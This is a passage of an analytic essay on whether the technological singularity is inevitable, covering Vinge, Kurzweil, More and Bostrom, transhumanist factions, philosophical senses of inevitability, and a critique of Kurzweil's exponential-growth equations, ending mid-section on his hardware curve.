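# Is the Technological Singularity Inevitable? Determinist Accounts and Their Transhumanist Critics

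## The singularity and the transhumanists who argued about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life at unprecedented speed. Some writers hold that it is inevitable whatever people decide. Others think it likely but avoidable, or doubt that it will come at all. Much of this dispute took place among transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It began on mailing lists in the 1990s and continues today in arguments over whether anyone can stop or steer advanced AI.

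### How the word got its meanings

Most versions of the singularity start from the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, with each step speeding up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1916–2009) described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than they can. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

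Good did not use the word "singularity" for this. John von Neumann apparently had used it in the 1950s, in conversation with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, but for accelerating progress in general. The present sense comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes the singularity as the change that follows when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge listed four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" along with their users, people might become so closely linked with their machines that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after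 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. He also thought the singularity limited what people could know about the future. He reported that science fiction writers had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable civilisations millions of years away, but now when they extrapolated carefully, they reached the unknowable quite soon.

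The name has caused trouble ever since, because in mathematics a singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had instead meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. By then he had reduced his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continues for some more years, and that once it exists, progress will take forms that people find harder to understand than past advances.

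Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an American inventor who joined Google in 2012, made the word "singularity" famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He meant a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected this to happen through a merger of people and machines. Daniel Smith compares Kurzweil's definitions in a Times of Israel blog post. In the 2005 definition, human intelligence expands "by a factor of trillions" by merging with its nonbiological form. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowers the figure to millions but keeps the date of 2045. A Publishers Weekly review of the 2024 book describes how the merger would work, with brain–computer interfaces adding layers of virtual neurons, held in the cloud, to the human neocortex. Kurzweil bases the date on his "law of accelerating returns", which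 claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next.

Vinge and Kurzweil mean different things by the singularity. Suppose a machine more intelligent than any human starts work in 2030. The singularity in Vinge's sense would have arrived or be about to, but in Kurzweil's sense it would still be some fifteen years off, because people would not yet have joined their minds to the machines. The two also disagree about what ends. Vinge wrote that the human era would, whereas Kurzweil prefers to call the later period "post biological" and thinks its inhabitants may properly count as human.

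Usage has remained inconsistent since. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* criticizes the many different ways people use the phrase, and defines it as a radical discontinuity in history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than humans. This definition is close to Vinge's but covers only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence.

### More's three versions and Bostrom's three claims

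Max More (born 1964) did the most to separate the different senses of "singularity." He is a British-born philosopher who moved to California and co-founded the Extropy Institute there in 1992. When Kurzweil asked him to define the term in the dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More said that it meant different things to different people and gave three meanings.

One version of the singularity is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which humans can no longer say anything useful about the future. More noticed that this version comes in two forms. Many people attach a date to the wall, and he mentioned estimates of around 2035. But one can also think of the horizon as moving. Faster change reduces how many years ahead anyone can see, while the horizon keeps receding as people advance towards it.

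In another version of the singularity, AI takes over progress. More also called this Moravec's Singularity, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, follows immediately after human-level AI, and the machines advance rapidly without the people who built them. Humans have no guaranteed place in this future. In the happier variants, benevolent machines raise humans to their own level by transferring their minds to computers, which is called uploading.

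More's own version is the surge. Technological progress keeps accelerating and carries people from the human condition to a posthuman one, with no ageing and far greater intelligence, within a period that historians would call brief. Nothing becomes infinite, and the change does not happen on a single day. People can be at different stages at the same time, and the parts of the change can arrive separately. More thought it fairly likely that very long lives would come before superintelligence.

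By 2002, More had changed his vocabulary but little else about his forecast. In 1998 he had written that he expected a surge and *not* a singularity. Now he counted the surge as a singularity "of the third kind" and said that he did see one coming. This makes it hard to tally which transhumanists "believed in the singularity", because the same forecast can count as belief or disbelief depending on how the word is defined.

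The 1998 remark comes from a symposium organised by Robin Hanson (born 1959), an economist who was then at Berkeley and later joined George Mason University. Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he recounts that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list. Kurzweil was not among the 34. The discussion still wandered, and ten days in, Hanson conceded defeat on the list, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans.

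In his contribution, Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, separated the concept into three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond a certain point humans can foresee practically nothing. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear whether the word "singularity" required all three. He asked whether there would have been a singularity if development went vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict a good deal about what followed. Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not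 talk past one another. Vinge answered that superintelligence was the core and that verticality was a plausible side effect.

The two lists partly overlap. Unpredictability is the same idea as More's wall. Superintelligence is part of More's AI takeover and is also one of several drivers of his surge. The surge is steep, but More denied that it would be anything like vertical.

Bostrom accepts one version of the singularity and rejects another. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argues for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, a forecast about as bold as anything in Vinge. Yet in Hanson's symposium he doubted that the aftermath would be unpredictable, and thought it unfortunate that some people had included unpredictability in the definition. He predicted, for example, that a superintelligence would probably send out a wave of space colonisation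 at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that we might learn a lot from its makers' values about what it would do with the territory.

### Transhumanists, and the groups among them

The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, when he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". The modern movement formed about thirty years later. Its aims include much longer lives, better memory and mood, and greater intelligence, and it values individual choice about all of these.

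Transhumanists have always disagreed about the singularity. Some think it a likely scenario, while others expect that progress in AI will never produce any very sudden change. Outsiders often assume that all transhumanists believe in it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes transhumanism as a movement whose members share the expectation that accelerating technology may converge on a moment of transformation called the Singularity. That description is too strong, because a person who wants drugs that improve concentration, or a treatment for ageing, can be a transhumanist without expecting a singularity of any kind.

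The extropians were the first organised group. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and the Extropy Institute followed four years later. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and the group's principles included boundless expansion, self-transformation and "dynamic optimism". Its early politics were libertarian. One principle was "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements emerge without anybody imposing them. More later replaced it with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but places less emphasis on markets. The group's mailing list probably mattered more than its doctrine, because many people first met transhumanist ideas there and Hanson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all used it to argue with one another.

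Anders Sandberg (born 1972), another regular, was then a neuroscience student in Sweden and later became a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He made a list of singularities before More did. It included a "transcension", in which people become something wholly different and unknowable. It also included an inflexion point, where the curve of progress begins to level off, though hardly anyone else in the debate used "singularity" to mean a slowdown.

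Singularitarians make the singularity their central concern. Mark Potts, an extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the name in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) redefined it as someone who works to bring the singularity about. That year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had no university post or degree and was still a teenager when he joined Hanson's symposium. On the list he counted Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the "Strong Singularitarians". In *Singularity*, a message in the same thread, Hanson (1998) asked whether these people meant the same thing by a strong singularity.

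Technoprogressives differ from the extropians mainly over politics. They hold that technological progress must go together with democratic political progress, and that neither is assured. Their main representative in this dispute is James Hughes (born 1961), a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut. In 2001 he became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998 to give the movement a more academically respectable home, open to transhumanists of all political views. Since 2004 Hughes has worked chiefly through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that he and Bostrom set up.

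These camps always overlapped. Bostrom posted on the extropians' list while he was building a rival organisation, and someone could be a technoprogressive in politics and a singularitarian about AI. The labels show what a person emphasised, but we can't tell from them alone whether that person thought the singularity was inevitable.

### Wanting it and doubting it

Some of those who most wanted a posthuman future were also the most certain of it. Yudkowsky told Hanson's symposium that every intelligent species goes through a singularity unless it dies out first, that humanity would be no exception, and that this was a good thing. Vinge admitted that he felt a strong emotional pull towards this view and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and certain to happen, and had succeeded whether or not either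 claim was true, though he added that sometimes both are.

Several other contributors supported the technology and wanted much the same future, but would not call it certain. Damien Sullivan, a regular on the list, accepted that minds a thousand times faster than ours might appear and overwhelm everyone, but did not think this inevitable, "or entirely likely". Sandberg worried that people would come to see the transcension as destiny and feel helpless before it. More took up transhumanism because human limitations had always dissatisfied him, and he told Kurzweil he hoped his own dates were too pessimistic.

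Kurzweil and More disagreed only narrowly in their 2002 dialogue. Kurzweil put the singularity at around 2045 and More's best guess was near the middle of the century, a difference that Kurzweil estimated at perhaps five years. They also had roughly the same kind of event in mind, since Kurzweil's equations described exponential growth and he accepted "surge" as a name for the result. More called Kurzweil's analysis of the trends the most persuasive that anyone had developed. But Kurzweil thought that halting the process was "essentially impossible", while More would call the outcome only "highly likely".

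## What it means to call the singularity inevitable

Kurzweil and More's remaining disagreement was mostly about the word "inevitable". The word is used so loosely that two people can argue about it for a long time without contradicting each other. One may mean that nobody could prevent the singularity, while the other denies only that anybody can know when it will come.

### How strong the claim is, and what it is about

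Claims about the singularity come in at least four strengths. The weakest is that it is possible, and a stronger one is that it is very likely. Conditional inevitability is the still stronger claim that it is bound to happen if some condition holds, usually that research continues. The strongest claim is that it will happen whatever anyone does.

A claim that the singularity is inevitable can be about its arrival, its date, its speed or its outcome for people, and someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A geologist, for example, can be sure that a volcano will erupt again without knowing in which decade, how violently, or whether the villagers will have left by then.

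The table below places real statements in the resulting grid. Most come from the 2002 dialogue between More and Kurzweil. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made one in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Another is the assumption behind a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity. The philosopher Petr Jedlička quotes it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

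| | Arrival | Date | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | | | More: "a runaway single-AI super-intelligence" | Kurzweil: "the possibility of technology going awry" |
| **Very likely** | More: "a highly likely scenario" | More: "probably not later than 2100" | | |
| **Inevitable on a condition** | Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in Jedlička: "the assumption of no external disruptions" | Dafoe, to 80,000 Hours: "a seeming inevitability to the time window" | | |
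| **Inevitable whatever anyone does** | Kurzweil: "halting this process is essentially impossible" | | Kurzweil: wars and upheavals "failed to provide the slightest dent in the pace" | |

Dafoe was talking about individual breakthroughs in AI, not a singularity. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any PhD student could experiment, so somebody would have found the ideas even if they hadn't been known already. A breakthrough of this kind can't come much before the hardware it needs and is unlikely to come much after. Its timing can therefore be predicted only roughly, and only if computing keeps getting cheaper.

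Kurzweil has two entries in the bottom row, but none there for date or outcome. He offered 2045 as an estimate. He told More that the survival of human values through the change was "what we need to strive for", which implies that he did not consider it guaranteed. At least in this exchange, the most determinist of the transhumanists treated only the singularity's arrival and pace as inevitable.

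A claim in one column is easily mistaken for a claim in another. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls the coming changes unstoppable, but says only that the future *can* be almost unimaginably great, if people plan for those changes. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) nevertheless credits him with foreseeing a future as "unimaginably great" as it is "unstoppable". That description would put Altman in the bottom row for both arrival and outcome, but his essay supports that placement only for arrival.

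### Inevitable relative to which choices?

An event is inevitable relative to a set of choices if it happens under every choice in the set, and avoidable if at least one choice leads to a future without it. Adding choices to the set can only make inevitability harder to establish, because the event must also happen under each new choice.

The claim that the singularity is "inevitable if research continues" covers only the choices under which research goes on. "Inevitable whatever anyone does" covers every possible choice and, taken literally, is false, because nobody would build a superintelligence if every engineer on Earth permanently stopped work tomorrow. A sensible determinist leaves that choice out because nobody expects people to make it, and claims only that the singularity happens under every choice people could *realistically* make. Much of the dispute is about which choices are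 realistic.

Whether the machine is inevitable also depends on whose choices we consider. Suppose two laboratories can each build it and both intend to. If either stops, the other will build it anyway. Each can truthfully say that the machine is inevitable relative to its own choices, but it isn't inevitable relative to their choices taken together, because both could stop. Moving from "I can't prevent this" to "we can't prevent this" requires a further reason, such as competition that keeps the laboratories from agreeing.

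The definition also separates inevitability from high probability. A bakery will very likely open tomorrow, but the baker could easily keep it shut. A large asteroid impact next year is very unlikely, but if one were a week away, nobody could stop it. More's list of things that could stop the surge mixes the two kinds of doubt. He named biological warfare and a culture that turns against change, which people choose, and he also wondered about a massive meteorite strike, which nobody chooses. The possible meteorite strike is a reason to think the singularity uncertain, but only the human choices are reasons to think it avoidable.

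### Determinism, fate and the doctor

Causal determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, then whatever happens was always going to happen. But determinism is equally compatible with a future in which the singularity happens and one in which it never does, so nobody can tell from determinism alone whether the singularity will happen.

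Determinism also doesn't make choices irrelevant, because choices are among the causes. If a government bans a line of research and the research stops, the ban stopped it, even if earlier events caused the ban. So an event can be avoidable even in a deterministic universe. An event can also be unavoidable in a universe that isn't deterministic. Physicists generally hold that nothing fixes the moment when a particular radioactive atom decays, yet about half of the atoms in a lump of radium will have decayed after one half-life, and no vote or treaty will change that.

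Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will occur regardless of what anyone does, so that effort makes no difference. Greek philosophers knew a famous argument for it as the "idle argument", because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything. Cicero reports it in *de Fato*, written in 44 BC. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
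2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate, so he answered the argument by attacking the words "whether or not". He said some events are fated only together with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. The first premise is then false, because the fact that something will happen doesn't imply that it would happen under either choice.

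In a passage quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, the Stoic scholar Keith Seddon objects that Chrysippus's reply doesn't refute the fatalist. If prior causes also made you call the doctor, in what sense did you exercise free will? That is a fair question about freedom, but the idle argument was about whether calling the doctor is useful, and Chrysippus's reply shows that it can be. The singularity dispute is also about whether action is useful. Whether a ban on research would prevent superintelligence doesn't depend on whether the legislators who passed it had free will.

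Like the birth of Oedipus, the singularity can't happen unless people do certain things first. Max More told Kurzweil that it would take "vast amounts of hard work, intelligence, determination", along with some wisdom and luck. So even if the singularity is coming, it doesn't follow that it will come whether or not anyone works on it, or that opposing it must be useless.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't prove that every effort makes a difference. People with no influence over AI research may well be right that the singularity's arrival doesn't depend on them. But effort can still affect how an inevitable event happens, as when a doctor shortens an illness that was going to end anyway or spares the patient a limp. To show that effort is pointless, a fatalist would also have to show that it doesn't affect the singularity's date, speed or outcome, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

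### What scholars mean by technological determinism

Technological determinism is a narrower doctrine that concerns technology and society rather than the whole universe. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) divided it into the questions of whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society on the people who use it.

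He thought technologies develop in a fixed order, and that the steam mill followed the hand mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He offered three pieces of evidence, which he admitted fell well short of proof. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most advances are small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Scientists also seem able to predict, in general terms, what technology will be able to do 25 or 50 years ahead. He explained the fixed order by two constraints. People can't apply knowledge they don't yet have, and they can't build what their industries aren't yet able to make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, knew what a steam engine required but had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder.

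Heilbroner's fixed order holds only for societies that want to develop such technology, and he pointed out that many have not. He also denied that it lets anyone draw up a timetable, so a singularity theorist can use his claim to argue that one stage leads to the next, but not to predict when. If, as his evidence suggests, technology makes no leaps and scientists can foresee its general shape decades ahead, that fits More's surge quite well but counts against a sudden break and against Vinge's opaque wall.

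Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism" about technology's effect on society. Factories shaped workers' lives a great deal by requiring them all to arrive when the machines started. But the Soviet Union ran what it called socialism on much the same machinery as capitalism. He also thought that technology only looked like an independent force in a period when technical change was no longer held back and the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". On this view, determinism would remain a problem until society built institutions that gave the public far stronger control over technology, which it might later do.

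Later scholars found that the label covered too many different things. The historian Cyrus Mody describes a brief "cottage industry", between 1985 and 1995, devoted to separating the strands of determinist thought. One of its best-known products was the political scientist Bruce Bimber's division into three accounts:

- On the **normative** account, a society has come to judge technology by efficiency and productivity alone and has stopped weighing other values against them. Technology then appears to run itself.
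- On the **nomological** account, the laws of nature and the current state of technology leave society only one possible course, whatever people want.
- On the **unintended consequences** account, people do make choices about technology, but they can't foresee or control the results.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account should be called technological determinism, because in the other two, human attitudes or mistakes determine much of what happens.

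Someone who claims that the singularity is inevitable whatever anyone does needs the nomological account, or something equally strong. Kurzweil often seems to offer it, since he told More that the laws of technological evolution imply at least a surge. But when he explained why nobody could halt the process, he gave a normative account, that "the ethos of scientific and technological progress is so deeply ingrained" in our civilisation. An ethos can be very hard to shift, but societies have changed theirs before, whereas a law of nature would operate regardless of a society's ethos. The unintended consequences account is more useful for arguing that nobody will be able to steer the outcome, and doesn't help to show that the singularity will arrive.

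Dafoe returned to the subject in a 2015 article that classified determinist claims, and he discussed several of them in the 80,000 Hours interview. "Technological politics" is the idea that people pursue political goals through design. Paris's straight boulevards, for example, helped cavalry reach riots. "Technological momentum" is the inertia a system gains after people have invested money and skill in it. Once a city has spread out to suit cars, it is hard to make it walkable again. Dafoe also included unintended consequences and proposed his own mechanism, in which economic and military competition eliminates societies that refuse useful technologies.

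Technological politics doesn't support determinism, because it makes technology an instrument of people's choices. Momentum supports the conditional claim that AI research will be hard to stop once enough money and talent have gone into it. Dafoe's competitive mechanism comes closest to supporting the claim that the singularity is inevitable, but it shows at most that no single group can prevent a technology through its own choices, as with the two laboratories.

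Dafoe also noticed that scholars who study technology close up, through particular decisions and meetings, nearly always conclude that people shape it, while those who study centuries of data tend to find trends that nobody seems to control. He suspects that both are right at their own scale. He compares the long-run historians to someone who noticed that the tides follow the Moon before anyone could explain how. People studying wind and ripples would have been wrong to dismiss that observation. The comparison is a good reason to take long trends seriously, but it can mislead. The Moon moves regardless of what people decide, whereas a trend in technology consists of people's decisions, and it is an open question whether they could decide differently.

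### Does anyone believe the strongest form?

The strongest view is worth refuting because popular writers have promoted it, even though few scholars defend it. When Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for the study of technology, he learned that technological determinism was a "straw man position" that no serious person defended. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) likewise reports that historians and sociologists of technology found such ideas laughable, but it criticizes popular writers for filling their work with them. The economist Lester Thurow had called technological change a "tectonic force", and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had listed twelve "laws" of the digital era.

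Singularity theorists were at least as bold. Fisher and Severini trace the first published claim that the singularity is inevitable to a 1983 article by Vinge. Vinge thought the technical process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important", so he was more certain that it would happen than how. Kurzweil called the singularity our "destiny" in 2001. In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. The only condition is that nature permits it, so the claim leaves nothing for people to decide.

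Most of these writers hedge somewhere. Kurzweil qualified his claim of impossibility with the word "essentially". Yudkowsky claimed that every intelligent species goes through a singularity unless it dies out first. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind whom Fisher and Severini count among the strong believers, devotes much of *The Coming Wave* (2023) to ways of containing the technologies he says are coming.

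The objection is right that none of these writers thinks superintelligence would appear if everyone stopped working on it. But several do think that no choice people will realistically make can prevent it, so this version of the claim is not a straw man. It is a strong claim about politics and human nature, and its defenders need to give evidence for it.

### Why More insisted on "highly likely"

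In the 2002 dialogue, Kurzweil's evidence was that nothing so far had stopped the trends. Two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had barely affected them. He compared legal and ethical restrictions to stones in a river, with progress flowing around them. His example was the stem cell controversy. He thought a ban on therapeutic cloning ignorant and destructive, but said it had sped up research on turning one type of cell directly into another, which he said would prove the better method anyway.

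More replied that he did not expect a cultural rebellion to stop progress worldwide either, but he wanted to challenge "the idea that progress is inevitable rather than simply highly likely". The history of ideas since the Enlightenment had made him wary of all arguments that something is inevitable, at least when they named a time. He also worried that people who thought the singularity was guaranteed would wait for others to deliver it. Even if progress could not be derailed everywhere, he thought it could certainly be derailed somewhere. His examples were a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical attention, a dissident executed for speaking out, and a patient who dies of a nerve disease because religious conservatives have halted research that might have helped.

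Kurzweil agreed strongly with the point about local setbacks but still called his differences with More "rather subtle". He was looking at worldwide averages over decades, and on that scale these deaths make no visible difference. As he told More, societies that still plough with oxen have not slowed Intel down. More was asking what would happen to particular people. The singularity may well arrive despite local setbacks, but that is little comfort to someone living where progress has stopped.

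However, More's examples don't quite prove what he wanted them to. Someone could be certain that the singularity will arrive and still grieve for the woman who dies in childbirth, because its arrival doesn't guarantee that any particular person will live to see it. The examples show that even if progress is inevitable, we can't infer who will benefit or when. More also raised the possibility that a terrorist attack with a deadly and highly infectious agent could set the whole world back for a long time, which is better evidence against inevitability itself.

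The trends Kurzweil cites survived the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, but none of those events was an attempt to stop computing. The Second World War did a great deal to start it, since governments paid for early electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. The trends may be very robust against accidents, but their survival is only weak evidence about what would happen if the major powers decided together to end them.

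### A dispute about history

More and Kurzweil argued about the Enlightenment and the Depression almost as much as about computers. Fisher and Severini, political theorists at Georgetown University, consider this typical. They hold that the big disagreements over AI's future are mainly philosophical and concern how history and technological change work much more than the technology itself.

One classification divides participants in the singularity debate into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Its main example of a weak transformationalist is Bostrom, who argued in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought that both conditions probably hold but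 that neither is guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini say that anyone in the debate must answer three questions, openly or not. Is intelligence possible in something that isn't biological, and could we recognise it? Over what span of time can anyone make sensible predictions about technology? And will innovation keep removing obstacles to further innovation faster than new ones arise? They describe three possible worlds for this last question. If obstacles multiply faster than new ideas can remove them, innovation stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If new ideas remove obstacles faster than they arise, each innovation makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity. They think science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions.

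The More–Kurzweil dialogue supports them up to a point. Both men had access to the same facts about computers, and much of their disagreement was about whether organisations and cultures slow everything down. More had watched companies buy powerful software and fail to reorganise to use it. Kurzweil answered that companies like that would not be the ones to thrive.

But More and Kurzweil also disagreed about technical matters. More doubted that hardware as powerful as a brain would immediately yield superhuman intelligence, and thought that programming tools were improving slowly. Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years. Evidence about software progress could show that one of them was wrong on that point, without any appeal to a philosophy of history.

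Fisher and Severini's own examples also suggest that evidence can help answer these questions. They cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether ideas are outpacing obstacles. They also describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of people. Adoption in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising. As Fisher and Severini say, people's assumptions about history may lead them to pick one curve over another, but the data can then show that they picked badly. Their claim that these questions "may never be fully answerable" is therefore too strong.

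Their division into strong and weak also conflates confidence that superintelligence will arrive with the belief that nobody could prevent it, which the definition of inevitability separates. They say that the strongest transformationalist must be absolutely sure about all three questions. But a person can be unsure whether superintelligence is feasible and still be convinced that nobody could prevent it if it is. Vinge's 1993 sentence expresses this view. Another person might be nearly certain that it will arrive but think that a few governments could stop it if they tried. The first person is more of a determinist than the second, despite being less confident about what will happen.

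Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about how the belief affects the people who hold it. If powerful companies and states are convinced that advanced AI is coming regardless, each has a reason to build it first, and together they may bring about the outcome they thought was inevitable. Fisher and Severini conclude that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. MIT Technology Review warned of the same self-fulfilling prophecy in 1998.

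Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. But he doesn't assume that the belief always hastens the technology. He criticises recent scenarios of gradual AI takeover because their feedback loops only make things worse, as if people would never push back. People who become convinced that a singularity is near may also organise against it. Jedlička calls the upheaval this expectation could cause a "social singularity", and thinks it might come before the technological one and change its course.

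## The argument from exponential trends

Kurzweil's confidence that nobody can halt the singularity comes mainly from a graph showing that the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys has climbed steadily since about 1900. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes this trend as his proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), Anna Sarosiek points out that he still calls human-level AI inevitable in his 2024 book.

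Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for more than a century, through wars and depressions.
2. It grows because people use each generation of tools to make a better one.
3. That feedback will keep working, so the growth will continue.
4. Enough computing power, together with knowledge of how the brain works, will produce machines more intelligent than people.
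5. So such machines will come, and the singularity with them.

### The law of accelerating returns

People use tools to make better tools, and Kurzweil calls this feedback the law of accelerating returns. He set it out most fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Engineers, for example, design new chips with software that runs on older chips. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of growth itself increases. Kurzweil thinks the same law governs biological evolution, and he considers technology a continuation of that evolution.

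Kurzweil explains exponential growth with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, the crop of one large field. By the last square, he is owed 18 million trillion grains. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that computing power had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put it just into the second half of the board.

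Kurzweil agrees that no single technology keeps doubling forever. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he plotted 49 machines, starting with the calculators that processed the 1890 United States census, and found that computing had already moved through five technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

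This is a good answer to the claim that the whole trend must end when transistors stop shrinking. But it is an inference from four successful transitions, and the feedback doesn't guarantee that a fifth successor will be ready on time.

Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That claim is much weaker, because there is no unit for measuring progress. We can count calculations per second, but we can't say how many calculations the wheel or the World Wide Web is worth. The evidence for his argument is therefore limited to computing.

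### The equations

In his dialogue with More, Kurzweil backed the law with a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. C₁ and C₂ are constants. He assumes that

V = C₁W

W = C₂∫V dt

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate, and accumulate faster when computers are more powerful. The yearly gain in knowledge, dW/dt, is therefore C₂V, and replacing V with C₁W gives

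dW/dt = C₁C₂W

Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge people already have, like money at compound interest. If they start with an amount W₀, the solution is

W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t)

This is an ordinary exponential, and V grows at the same rate.

Kurzweil then adds spending. Suppose that N, the amount of money people spend on computing, grows exponentially too, so that N = N₀e^(gt). New knowledge now depends on all the computing in use, which is N times V:

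dW/dt = C₁C₂N₀e^(gt)W

Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

However, Kurzweil gave a different solution in the dialogue, as he had in 2001. Apart from constants, it is (b^(ct))^(dt). He called this a double exponential, but raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals b^(cdt²) and grows only like exp(t²). If growth is 10 per cent a year now and 20 per cent a decade from now, then under exp(t²) the rate rises by 10 percentage points each decade and reaches 60 per cent after fifty years, whereas under a double exponential it doubles each decade and reaches 320 per cent.

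Kurzweil corrected the form of his solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The earlier mistake didn't affect his forecasts, because he took his dates from a separate curve fitted to the historical data. He used the equations only to explain why the curve should have the shape it does.

Kurzweil's equations are a fragile explanation of exponential growth. Suppose that, with spending held constant, knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W^a. When a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. In the appendix, Kurzweil shows that any larger value makes W infinite at a definite date, a possibility that Moravec had pressed on him. He doesn't consider smaller values. If a is one half, quadrupling knowledge only doubles the speed of discovery, and W grows like t², far slower than any exponential. Better tools help produce still better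 tools in all of these cases, so this feedback alone does not establish exponential growth, and its strength has to be measured.

### The curve against the hardware

The curve Kurzweil fitted gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

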